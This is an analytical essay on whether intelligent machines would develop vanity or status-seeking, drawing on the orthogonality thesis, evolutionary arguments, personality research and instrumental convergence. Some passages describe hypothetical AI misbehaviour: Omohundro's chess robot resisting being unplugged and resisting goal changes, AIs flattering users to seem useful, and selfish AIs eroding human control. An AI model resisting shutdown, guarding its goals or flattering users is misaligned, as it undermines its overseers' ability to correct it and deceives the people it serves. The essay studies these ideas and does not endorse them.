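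In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and says that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. He argues that human reasoning comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. People see the two together so often that they mistake these goals for part of intelligence.

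If intelligence is defined as just skill at reaching goals, then it can't include a desire for status, whatever the facts about brains and computers are. But engineers build particular systems by particular methods, and a method that makes a system more capable could also give it new motives. So we can't tell from the definition whether a given machine will have motives of its own.

In the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. They suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not associate intelligence with dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while male elephants live in looser groups and often fight for dominance because only the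 strongest get to mate.

Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, yet only the males fight for rank. This difference can be explained by the sexes' different reproductive strategies, but not by intelligence. So intelligence need not produce a drive for dominance in animals that evolved. That is encouraging, but the example concerns dominance and not admiration, and we can't infer from it what processes other than natural selection would produce.

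### Selfishness and flattering beliefs

In 2001 Yudkowsky made a more detailed version of the argument, covering both goals and beliefs. On goals, he argued that selection acts mainly on individuals, so it gives each person goals centred on themselves. These goals have the same structure in everyone, but each refers to the person who holds it. People therefore tend to assume that any mind must care about itself, and that an unselfish machine would have to suppress its natural selfishness.

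Yudkowsky thinks this is backwards, because selection adds selfishness to a mind. An AI with the goal of helping people would still have information about itself and would look after its own parts when that helped. But he compares this to his computer, which is useful to him but whose welfare he doesn't value for its own sake. If you asked such an AI about its own welfare, it might understand the question without seeing why the answer should matter.

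He also answers the suggestion that a mind will value itself simply because it can think about itself. If self-reference were the cause, he argues, the goal system would value itself, since it is the part that does the valuing. Humans instead value the whole person, which is what reproduces. The argument is neat but probably doesn't settle the matter, because a mind might value whatever it represents as itself. In people that is usually the whole body, for reasons that need not involve reproduction. For example, the whole body moves together and feels pain.

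The part about beliefs bears more directly on arrogance. Yudkowsky imagines four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. One admits he wants the job for its perks. Another wants to serve the tribe and says, accurately, that she would do about as well as anyone else. A third also wants to serve the tribe but honestly and wrongly believes he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her motives and her ability.

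People who admit they want status for its perks give others no reason to support them, and people who judge themselves accurately have nothing impressive to promise. Liars can make impressive promises, but other people are good at spotting lies. People who sincerely overestimate themselves can promise a great deal without showing any sign of lying. If they regularly win support, and their children inherit the tendency, selection will favour people who think too highly of themselves.

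Experiments fit this rather well. According to Anderson and colleagues, people tend to see overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status. In one experiment, researchers increased some participants' desire for status by asking them to imagine starting a job with good prospects of promotion. Those participants then rated themselves more highly than others did on skills that matter in business, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic skills.

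Yudkowsky argues that a machine without this history has no more reason to flatter itself than to flatter a tadpole in a puddle. He admits that this isn't strictly true, because a fault inside a machine is more likely to involve one of the machine's own parts than a tadpole. He thinks engineers would have to supply three conditions to recreate the human bias: a society in which machines compete and cooperate, politics in which they can lie or tell the truth, and an outward sign, like a human face, that shows what a machine believes and is hard to fake. He thinks that doing this on purpose would be very reckless and that it couldn't happen by accident.

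As with retaliation, his argument is weaker for a system that learns from human writing, because such a system could pick up flattering beliefs about itself even if none of the three conditions held. The argument therefore supports the claim that self-flattery needs a cause more strongly than the claim that machines will lack one.

### Whether another kind of selection could do the same work

The main objection to the evolutionary argument is that natural selection can happen without biology. It requires only that things vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions spread more than others. If machines competed in this way, they might develop motives like ours.

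Tracy and Laurin imagine machines that compete for electricity and bandwidth. They assume that the surviving machines will be those with a built-in goal of increasing their own efficiency or productivity, which would play the role that reproduction plays for genes. Machines that help others now in exchange for help later would win more of the limited resources. They would need partners, so a good reputation would be useful to them.

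Their caveat, that machines could read each other's contents, affects this last step. A person has to judge a possible ally from his face, his promises and what the neighbours say about him, so people benefit from making a good impression. A machine that could inspect another's programs and records would not need to rely on impressions, because it would find out if the other was lying or had honestly overestimated itself. Yudkowsky's sincere but overconfident candidate would lose his advantage in a tribe where anyone could look up his true abilities.

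The caveat is weaker for neural networks than for the programs Tracy and Laurin seem to have had in mind. One computer can copy all of a network's numbers from another in minutes, but that doesn't reveal what the network will do. Even researchers with full access to a network still struggle to explain its behaviour. Companies also keep the numbers of their best models secret, so machines from different companies may have to rely on track records and promises when they deal with each other, much as people do. Many machines also mainly need to impress humans, who can't read their contents.

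Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection among AIs is likely and doesn't require machines to control their own electricity. He argues that AIs will meet the three conditions for selection. They will vary, because companies, armies and private users will want different ones. Later AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adjust what already works, and even an AI trained from scratch usually reuses an earlier design or data. Some AIs will also spread more than others, because people adopt the ones that serve them best. He compares this to web browsers, where Chrome spread, rivals imitated it and Internet Explorer died out.

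Hendrycks concludes from this that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He uses the word as biologists do, for behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. An AI could be selfish in this sense without having any opinion of itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, even counts an AI's behaviour as selfish when it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

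To see what selection would do to vanity in particular, we can use the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of how selection changes a trait. If copies are faithful, it says that

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is how much of the trait each version has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if versions with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose that half of all AI versions seek applause (*z* = 1) and half do not (*z* = 0). If the applause-seekers leave three copies each and the others leave two, the covariance is 0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5. The change is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1, so the share of applause-seekers rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. But if users find applause-seekers tiresome, and these leave one copy each while the others still leave two,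 their share falls to a third.

Hendrycks's three conditions imply that selection will happen, but whether it favours vanity depends on who does the copying and what they like. His list of traits that might spread includes being useful, merely appearing useful, preserving oneself and seeking power. An AI that appears useful by telling users what they want to hear is seeking approval, at least in its behaviour. But an AI that treats its users with contempt will probably lose them.

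The equation also doesn't distinguish between an AI that seeks applause for its own sake and one that seeks it in order to be copied, as long as they behave alike. As in Yudkowsky's argument about instincts, a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out when applause would help it, so selection would favor a taste for applause less strongly. The AI might still acquire the taste if that were simpler for training to produce.

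Yudkowsky had already replied to a version of this objection. He distinguished natural selection from directed evolution, in which engineers choose which AIs to keep. If engineers kept the AIs that scored best on a test of reasoning, an AI that tried its best for the sake of its users would gain nothing by becoming selfish. He thought that even if its goals changed at random, it would probably end up wanting above all to solve the test problems.

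The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks along similar lines in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AIs may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare the process to animal domestication. Breeders can select dogs for obedience and a gentle temper, and companies can likewise select docile AIs. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that go feral and reproduce without human supervision.

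Hendrycks expects competition to push us towards that case. He describes companies that check an AI's work carefully at first, stop checking after months without a mistake, and eventually let AIs design the next AIs. He also expects AI generations to get much shorter. At one generation a minute, the 1,400 generations in the earlier example would take less than a day. For now, though, training a large model from scratch takes months, and people decide which models to train and sell, so the selection is much closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild.

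The results of domestication depend on the breeder's judgement. Breeders have produced friendly dogs, but also bulldogs that can hardly breathe, because people liked flat faces. If people like to be flattered, then selection by people could produce machines that are very keen to please. It's harder to see how it would produce machines that think they are better than us, unless customers liked that too.

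### Intelligence and narcissism in people

If intelligence produced vanity, we might expect cleverer people to be vainer. Zador and LeCun write that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they cite no evidence. Their claim would also be true if intelligence made no difference, because the smartest people are rare in any large group. Psychologists have studied the question more carefully, although they have usually measured narcissism or broad personality traits rather than vanity itself.

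The largest collection of data is in *Meta-Analytic Relations Between Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2023) by Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones. They combined 60,690 correlations between 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities, from millions of people. Intelligence is related to several parts of personality, of which openness to ideas is the best known. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues give a simpler picture in *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), which pools data from 162,636 people. Of the five broad traits psychologists most often measure, openness had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at .20, followed by neuroticism at −.09.

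A correlation of .20 means that differences in one trait account for about 4% of the differences in the other (.20² = .04). Agreeableness, the broad trait that includes modesty, had a weaker correlation with intelligence than neuroticism did, and accounts for less than 1%. You could therefore infer almost nothing about someone's modesty from a very high score on an intelligence test.

The results for narcissism are similar. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested the popular idea of the evil genius in *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (2013). They pooled 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and any of the dark triad traits: narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people).

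Narcissism is, however, related to how intelligent people think they are. *Why Do Narcissists Care So Much About Intelligence?* (2020), a research review by Marcin Zajenkowski and Michael Dufner, focuses on grandiose narcissism, the bold and self-assured kind, rather than the anxious and easily hurt kind. People high in grandiose narcissism rate their own intelligence highly, but their test scores are much like everyone else's. They also care about being intelligent, perhaps because intelligence earns respect.

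This fits the experiment in which a stronger desire for status made people rate their own thinking more highly. It seems more likely that wanting admiration makes people think they're clever than that being clever makes them want admiration, though the survey data alone can't show which comes first. Either way, the stereotype of the conceited genius may come in large part from conceited people who only claim to be geniuses.

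These near-zero correlations don't show that an intelligent machine won't be vain. A correlation can only pick up differences between the people in the study, and nearly all of them have the same basic kind of brain. If you surveyed people about their health and counted their lungs, the number of lungs would correlate with very little, because almost everybody has two, even though lungs are important to health. If every human brain likewise comes with a desire for status, a survey of humans can't show what happens in a mind without one.

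Such a survey also can't rule out a threshold. Perhaps any mind intelligent enough to imagine how others see it starts to care what they think. Almost every adult passed that point in early childhood, so a study of adults would find no correlation between intelligence and status seeking even if the theory were true. A strong positive correlation would have been just as hard to interpret, because schools that teach children to reason might also teach them to compete for prizes, and a machine could learn to reason without being taught to compete.

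The human data count against the idea that each increase in intelligence brings a little more vanity. If that were a general law about minds, it should hold among people, and it apparently doesn't. Surveys of people can't show whether intelligence can exist without any concern for status. To find that out, researchers would need to study intelligent systems that have neither human ancestors nor human teachers.

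## Can any level of intelligence go with any motive?

Nobody has built a generally intelligent system that has neither human ancestors nor human teachers, so researchers can't yet test whether one would care about its standing. Philosophers have asked whether a highly intelligent mind without that concern is even possible. Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that such a mind is possible. His claim, called the orthogonality thesis, applies to all motives, including vanity.

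### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His thesis is that more or less any amount of this skill could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine far cleverer than any human could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

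The words "more or less" allow some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, which takes some processing power. And if a mind could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid, it might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's 2013 version of the thesis, which Myers and Everett (2026) quote in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, similarly excludes goals that are too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

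For vanity, these exceptions matter mostly in systems too simple to represent what others think of them. If a machine can represent others' opinions of it, none of the exceptions forces it to care about those opinions or prevents it from caring.

Applied to vanity, the argument is as follows:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach goals.
2. The same skill can serve very different final goals, so having the skill does not settle which goals a system has.
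3. Being admired is one possible final goal among many.
4. Therefore, a highly intelligent system could be vain, modest or neither.

The machine that counts sand would be neither, since it need not have any view of its own merits, high or low.

Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which is easiest to see in a chess program that plays whichever move has the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program still looks just as far ahead, but it plays to lose.

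Planning in general can work in the same way. A planner can estimate how likely each outcome is if it follows a given plan, and then rate the plan by

value of a plan = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

where *P* is the probability of an outcome and *U* is how much the planner wants it. Suppose a program can answer a customer frankly, with a 90% chance of solving his problem and a 40% chance of winning his praise, or flatter him, with a 60% chance of solving it and an 80% chance of praise. If *U* is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, frankness wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If *U* is 1 for praise and 0 otherwise, flattery wins by 0.8 to 0.4. A more intelligent program would estimate the probabilities better, and it might think of a third answer that beats both. But better estimates of *P* don't tell it which *U* to use.

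This planner is an unusually clear example because it stores its knowledge and its goals separately. In a neural network, the same adjustable numbers produce both, and nobody knows how to swap one goal for another by editing them directly. The goals are therefore harder to change, but intelligence still doesn't require any particular goal.

Many people find it hard to believe that a brilliant machine might not care about admiration. This may be because admiration is so pleasant to us that it seems desirable in itself, and we expect any sufficiently clever mind to notice. Bostrom borrows an example of the same mistake from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though any creature would find her attractive. The artist apparently treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking.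 Bostrom thinks an alien from a social species might well care about its reputation, because it would have evolved among rivals and allies. But he argues that an artificial mind need not care about reputation for its own sake.

### Whether the argument needs Hume

The thesis derives partly from David Hume's theory of motivation. Hume held that belief can't move anyone to act without some desire. A man who believes it's raining will take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. On this view, a machine could learn everything about admiration, including how much people enjoy it, and still not want it.

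If Hume was right that beliefs alone don't produce motives, Bostrom can answer the objection that enough intelligence will bring certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is worth having, and that those beliefs will bring motives. A machine could have the beliefs without the motives.

But many philosophers think Hume was wrong, and that a person who sincerely believes he ought to do something is already at least slightly motivated to do it. Bostrom therefore offers three ways to keep the thesis without relying on Hume. First, even if beliefs can motivate, a strong enough standing desire would outweigh them. A machine might conclude that applause is worthless and keep seeking it anyway, much as a doctor may smoke. Second, even a highly intelligent machine might lack the motivating beliefs. It could be superb at engineering and never form an opinion about what is worth wanting. Third, engineers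 might build a system so unlike a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers reliably towards some result.

The reply about overriding desires makes the largest concession, which is that intelligence could add a motive to every mind that has enough of it, as long as other motives can outweigh it. So a follower of Hume can hold that a clever machine might be wholly indifferent to what is worth having, while someone who rejects Hume may have to accept that the machine would feel some motivation to pursue it but could act on other desires. This difference doesn't matter for the question of vanity, because both views allow for very intelligent machines that seek applause and ones that don't.

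### Which minds are likely

The thesis is about which minds are possible, though people easily mistake it for a prediction. If engineers built a thousand highly intelligent machines and every one was vain, the thesis could still be true, because the engineers might have been able to build a modest one. We therefore can't infer from the thesis whether the machines people actually build will be vain.

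Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine any goal we like. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis more cautiously as the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, whether that is human welfare or an aversion to power. So we can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will or won't be vain.

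To predict what a particular machine will want, we need to know how it was made. Bostrom suggests asking what goals its designers tried to give it and how competent they were, or whether it inherited motives from a human, as a copy of a human brain might. Kurzweil's forecast of emotional machines relied on this kind of inheritance. Bostrom also suggests asking which means would be useful for almost any goal.

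He also wrote in 2012, before large language models, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values and dispositions. Engineers now get humanlike conversation by training a network on human writing, and they find it hard to give such a network exactly one simple goal. This doesn't undermine the thesis itself, but it makes his guess about which minds would be easiest to build look much less reliable.

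Some of the evidence people bring against the thesis is about what is likely, while the thesis is about what is possible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests language models on the decisions that machines face in science fiction, and presents its results as a challenge to the thesis. It argues that systems closer to general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, and so would be unlikely to behave like Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. But the models it tested learned from human writing, which is full of common sense as well as facts, so the results can't show that intelligence would bring common sense to a machine trained differently. They also can't show that a machine like Bostrom's is impossible.

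### Whether the thesis uses too narrow a meaning of intelligence

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that machines will overtake us, they mean human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about one's own goals, but when they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon argue that the warning works only if the word means the same thing in both claims, and that neither meaning makes both claims plausible.

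The objection is to the argument that AI could destroy humanity, but it applies here too. Someone who asks about a computer that matches the human mind presumably means intelligence in the broad sense. A middle-aged man can ask himself why he still cares what his old classmates think of his car, and sometimes he stops caring. A machine that couldn't ask such a question would fall short of a human in one respect, however well it planned.

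A machine that can reflect on its goals still needs something to judge them by, and the obvious candidates are its other goals. If it wants both applause and accurate answers, it may notice that chasing applause makes its answers worse, and give up the applause. But it could equally give up accuracy to get more applause, depending on which it cared about more to begin with. The objection does weaken the thesis as a claim about general intelligence, because some combinations of goals might not survive reflection. It gives us no reason, though, to expect reflection to create vanity in a machine that had none.

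*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) sides with Bostrom and uses the word "wisdom" for what his definition of intelligence omits. On its account, intelligence is the ability to work within a given goal, and wisdom includes judging whether the goal deserves the effort. It rejects the idea that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data, and points out that if intelligence did imply wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. The distinction is helpful but rather weak as an argument against Müller and Cannon, who could reply that a mind without any of this wisdom isn't intelligent in the ordinary sense. As with Pinker's definition of intelligence, the choice of words can't settle whether training that improves a machine's planning also improves its judgement about goals.

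Another objection comes from biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, and an organism learns what it needs to survive and flourish. A dog, for example, learns a lot about smells and almost nothing about typefaces. Evolved intelligence therefore has values built into it.

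This seems right about animals, and it probably explains why people are so good at noticing how others regard them. But the thesis doesn't require a mind's knowledge and goals to develop separately. The machine that counts sand would also learn mainly what was useful for its goal, and if the goal were difficult enough, that could include physics, engineering and a fair amount of human psychology. The objection also leaves open which values a learning machine would have. In the first stage of its training, a language model learns whatever helps it predict text, which is a very different pressure from having to find food and allies. If learning always instills some values, it makes sense to look at how a particular machine learned.

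### Whether a rational mind would give up vanity

An older objection is that a sufficiently rational mind would recognize which aims are worth having and adopt them. Myers and Everett trace this idea through several philosophers. Socrates argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, because virtue is a kind of knowledge. Kant based moral agency on reason. Some modern moral realists hold that reasoning can discover facts about what we ought to do, and that any rational agent who grasps these facts will be motivated to act on them.

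If this is correct, the orthogonality thesis is false, at least for fully rational minds. In that case, machines should also become less vain as they become more intelligent. Vanity is by definition an excessive concern with admiration, so a vain mind that saw what was worth wanting would see that it wanted admiration too much. Arrogance is partly a mistake, because it involves claiming more than one has, and better judgement ought to reduce mistakes. If the esteem of others really is worth something, a rational machine would want to deserve it, as the young Lincoln said he did, and that isn't vanity.

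A machine could be very good at winning applause and still lack whatever faculty reveals that applause isn't worth much. Bostrom makes a similar point using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Offered a mild ache on Wednesday or agony on Tuesday, he chooses agony. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but he points out that the man might still be excellent at planning, and could efficiently move every painful dental appointment to a Tuesday.

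Psychopaths are a real example of the same gap. Myers and Everett cite work suggesting that some of them are highly intelligent and understand moral rules quite well but feel little inclination to follow them. The surveys of intelligence and personality described earlier also count slightly against the objection. If insight into what is worth wanting made people much less vain, more intelligent people should be noticeably less narcissistic, and on average they aren't. A defender of the objection could reply that even the most intelligent people aren't rational enough for the effect to appear. That reply is hard to refute, but it gives us little reason to believe the effect exists.

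A related proposal relies on consistency instead of insight. In 2008, Mark Waser suggested that AIs under only mild constraints would converge on certain moral systems because, according to the philosopher Alan Gewirth, a consistent agent must respect the basic rights of other agents. Roughly, if you claim freedom because you are an agent with purposes, you must grant it to everyone else with purposes. Even if this argument works for freedom, it does little about arrogance. An arrogant chess player claims deference because he is the best player in the club, not because he has purposes, and he can say without contradiction that he would defer to anyone better.

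### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Many people without philosophical training seem to share the rationalists' expectation. Myers and Everett tested this in nine experiments with about 3,900 participants, and registered their plans in advance. In one experiment, 695 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. They read that experts had found Tom or the machine to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and were told to assume the experts were right. Participants who read about high intelligence expected more morality, whether they were judging Tom or the machine.

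Perhaps the participants meant only, and quite reasonably, that an intelligent machine would know more about morality. To check, Myers and Everett ran later experiments that defined intelligence as Bostrom does, as only the ability to achieve one's goals. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding why people call something wrong, and moral motivation, meaning concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. In one experiment, participants read about an agent with very low intelligence, then about a breakthrough that gave it superhuman intelligence. Ratings of its moral competence rose the most, but ratings of its moral motivation rose too. The standardised effect on motivation was 1.07 for the machine and 0.56 for Tom, which are large and medium by the usual conventions in psychology.

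In the last experiment, 365 people used sliders to rate how much the breakthrough itself would change each trait. They expected moral motivation to increase by similar amounts in the machine (0.92) and the human (0.89). They also expected both to become more trustworthy and more dangerous.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't treat intelligence and motives as independent. They're weaker evidence of what people think of ordinary clever machines, because the comparison was usually with a machine of very low intelligence, and participants may have doubted that such a machine could be motivated to do anything. Myers and Everett didn't ask about vanity or arrogance. But a machine that cares more about fairness and helping others sounds almost like the opposite of an arrogant one, so popular opinion must include more than a fear of conceited machines. People's views may also depend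 on where the intelligence comes from. Myers and Everett mention an earlier study in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when a human had acquired it through brain technology.

None of this shows what intelligent machines are like. Myers and Everett note that the participants' guess may be roughly accurate for current AIs, since more capable models tend to match human moral judgements more closely. They attribute this mostly to expensive safety training, not to intelligence. If a company trained a very capable model without that training, people who had learned to trust clever machines would trust it for the wrong reason.

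### Minsky, McCarthy and the use of pride

Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who helped start the AI laboratory at MIT in the late 1950s, disagreed about how hard it would be to build an intelligent machine without humanlike feelings. In a 1998 interview with The New York Times, partly reprinted on the blog Afflictor, Minsky said McCarthy thought smart machines could do without humanlike emotions. Minsky himself thought engineers would have to "go to great lengths" to keep such machines from being acquisitive and wanting control.

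Minsky's reason was that solving problems takes resources, and resources are limited. This gives a machine a reason to want more memory or money, but it could want them as a means, without any emotion. His separate theory about pride is more relevant to vanity.

Minsky regarded emotions as ways of thinking. When a person is afraid, for example, avoiding danger takes priority and long-range planning partly shuts down. In *Part II. Attachments and Goals* (2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he explains what pride and shame might be for. A child called Carol tries to fill a cup with mud. She fails with a fork and succeeds with a spoon, so she learns that spoons work better. When a stranger scolds her, she learns to avoid the place. When her mother scolds her for the mess, she feels ashamed and learns that playing with mud was not a good thing to want. If her mother had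 praised her, she would have felt proud, and making mud cakes would have become a more respectable goal.

So Carol learns what to want through pride and shame, and learns how to get it by trial and error. Minsky thought ordinary theories of learning didn't explain how we learn what to want, because a reward for pressing a lever explains only how an animal learns a new way to get food. In the Edge interview *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, he says he reached the idea while thinking about how to design machines that could learn goals as well as subgoals. He concluded that new values must come from some external source.

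Minsky also thought that praise should change a child's goals only if it comes from someone she is attached to, whom he calls an imprimer. Otherwise, any stranger could make her want whatever he liked. Later she builds a mental model of her imprimers and can feel proud or ashamed even when they are away. Minsky takes this to be the beginning of a conscience. He admits that nobody had found the machinery for this in the brain. When an imaginary student in the chapter objects that compliments affect him even when they come from people he doesn't respect, Minsky replies that attachment can be only part of the explanation.

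That student sounds a little vain. On Minsky's theory, we might think of vanity as a fault that gives anybody's applause the effect that only a parent's praise should have. Pride, as he describes it, need not lead to vanity. It makes Carol want to bake more mud cakes, which she could happily do with nobody watching.

To acquire new goals, a machine would need something that serves the same function as pride, but judging by language models, it need not be much like pride. In the second stage of training, people score a model's answers, and these scores can change what the model tends to aim at, so they are an external source of values, as Minsky wanted. But this training works whether or not the model feels anything or represents the people judging it, who are usually strangers to it.

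Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about emotions in general in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An emotion may be very useful in a human brain, but an AI could do the same job in another way. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* suggests predicting a powerful AI's behaviour by asking what it would have to do to succeed, just as we would predict a strong chess program's next move by asking which move would win. This is good advice for an AI that pursues its goals very efficiently, but less reliable for one that still has many habits from its training.

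In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), McCarthy wanted robots to know a good deal about themselves. For example, a robot should be able to work out that its memory doesn't contain the answer to a question and that it must look elsewhere. But he thought that humanlike emotions would take a special effort, separate from making the robot intelligent. In the section on emotions, which the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces, he argued against Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher's 1981 claim that sufficiently intelligent robots would have emotions automatically.

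McCarthy's argument starts from the fact that people reason mostly with the ideas they are conscious of, and that one more idea can overturn a conclusion. If you know that today is Monday and that the bank opens on Mondays, you will conclude that it's open, until you remember that today is a holiday. McCarthy thought that emotions affect reasoning by controlling which ideas come to mind. Anger, for example, brings up thoughts about the person you're angry with and ways to attack him. In humans, chemicals in the brain do this, and we inherited this mechanism from other animals. Engineers could imitate it by storing a number for a robot's level of fear and using that number to control which sentences enter its short-term memory. But they would have to add this on purpose, and McCarthy thought they shouldn't. If a robot needs to react to danger, they can include the reaction among its goals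 and let it weigh the danger against everything else.

He also warned about a process that Minsky admired. People learn ideas of good and bad to please their parents, and these ideas can become independent of that goal. Minsky saw this as how children come to have values at all, but McCarthy saw it as a fault that engineers shouldn't copy, because a robot's subgoals could come to dominate the larger goals behind them. A robot that first sought praise to check its work, and came to prefer the praise, would have this fault.

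Minsky and McCarthy disagreed less than it first appears. Minsky said that preventing acquisitiveness would be difficult, not that it was impossible, and McCarthy agreed that engineers could build emotional robots if they tried, so both positions are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. They differed over what a machine would be like if nobody took special care, which depends on how it is built. McCarthy was thinking of robots that store facts about themselves as sentences in a logical language. He seems to have the better argument for those robots, since a programmer who writes no rule for panic will not normally get panic. But engineers may have to make a special effort to keep humanlike reactions out of a network that learns from human writing.

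McCarthy also wanted to leave emotions out of robots because of how people would react. If robots looked sad, bored or angry, he wrote, humans would treat them as persons, beginning with the children. The robots would then probably gain some status in human society, even if they had never wanted it.

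## Seeking status as a means to other ends

A machine can seek status without being vain. For example, an agent might want good ratings only because they bring it work. A good reputation might be useful for many other goals too.

### Means that suit almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Minsky's remark that problem-solving machines would seek memory and money was an informal version of it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he derived other drives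 in the same way. The robot should try to get resources that would help it play better, and it should resist changes to its goal that would mean less chess.

Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent has to struggle against. Most adults file a tax return because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. A machine could likewise look after its reputation because doing so helps it achieve its other goals, without having an urge for status.

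Neither list includes reputation. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro groups the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Other agents matter mostly because they hold resources, which a machine might get by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. A good reputation would presumably help with trade and manipulation, and a frightening one with domination, but theft is usually easier for an agent that others don't know about.

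An AI could, however, develop two of the three ingredients of vanity as means to other ends. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that an AI able to modify itself has a strong reason to model itself carefully, because a careless change could permanently alter its goals. It seems fair to infer that an AI that trades with others also has a reason to model what they think of it. But neither reason would make the AI care about others' opinions as ends in themselves.

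Reputation probably belongs on the list only where others control something the machine needs. A solar panel produces electricity even for a machine that everybody hates, but a good reputation does nothing for a machine until other people act on it. Bostrom notes that people pile up wealth partly to gain status, and he warns against concluding that a superintelligence without rivals would be content with few resources, since it could use them for almost any goal. But reputation would be useless to a machine that had nobody to deal with.

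The condition does hold for the AIs that companies sell now. People decide whether to run them, which jobs to give them and when to replace them.

### Useful reputation and vanity in numbers

Suppose an AI agent translates contracts and earns 1 for each job. It expects 10 jobs next month. This month it can spend extra effort on an elegant layout, at a cost of 2. The layout doesn't make the translations more accurate, but it impresses clients, whose recommendations raise next month's jobs to 15. The agent nets 15 − 2 = 13 instead of 10, so it makes the effort.

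Now suppose the service will close at the end of the month. Clients would admire the layout as much as ever, but with no next month, the agent would lose 2 by making the effort and gain nothing, so it stops.

A second agent is identical except that it values being admired at an extra 3. In an ordinary month it also makes the effort, so the two agents look the same. In the last month it still makes the effort, because the 3 from being admired minus the 2 for the effort leaves 1, which is better than 0.

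We can write what each agent tries to maximise as

U = R + wE

where R is its reward after costs, E is the esteem it receives (here 1 if clients admire the layout and 0 if they don't), and w is how much weight it gives to esteem for its own sake. The first agent has w = 0. It still seeks esteem in most months, but only because esteem raises R. The second has w = 3. Vanity requires w to be above zero. Strictly, it also requires w to be too high, since vanity is an excessive concern, and few people would call an agent vain for giving up a hundredth of a job to be admired. The formula doesn't tell us where excess begins, but it does turn the question into one about a quantity that an experimenter could estimate.

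Each test below changes one part of the arrangement. The numbers are each agent's gain from the elegant layout, compared with doing nothing.

| Situation | Agent with w = 0 | Agent with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 5 − 2 = 3, makes the effort | 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, makes the effort |
| No audience: nobody will see the layout, so no extra jobs follow | −2, stops | −2, stops |
| No payoff: clients admire the layout, but no extra jobs follow | −2, stops | 3 − 2 = 1, continues |
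| Higher cost: the layout costs 6 | 5 − 6 = −1, stops | 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, continues |
| Same payoff without admiration: an advert costing 1 brings the same five jobs | Buys the advert (4 against 3) | Chooses the layout (6 against 4) |

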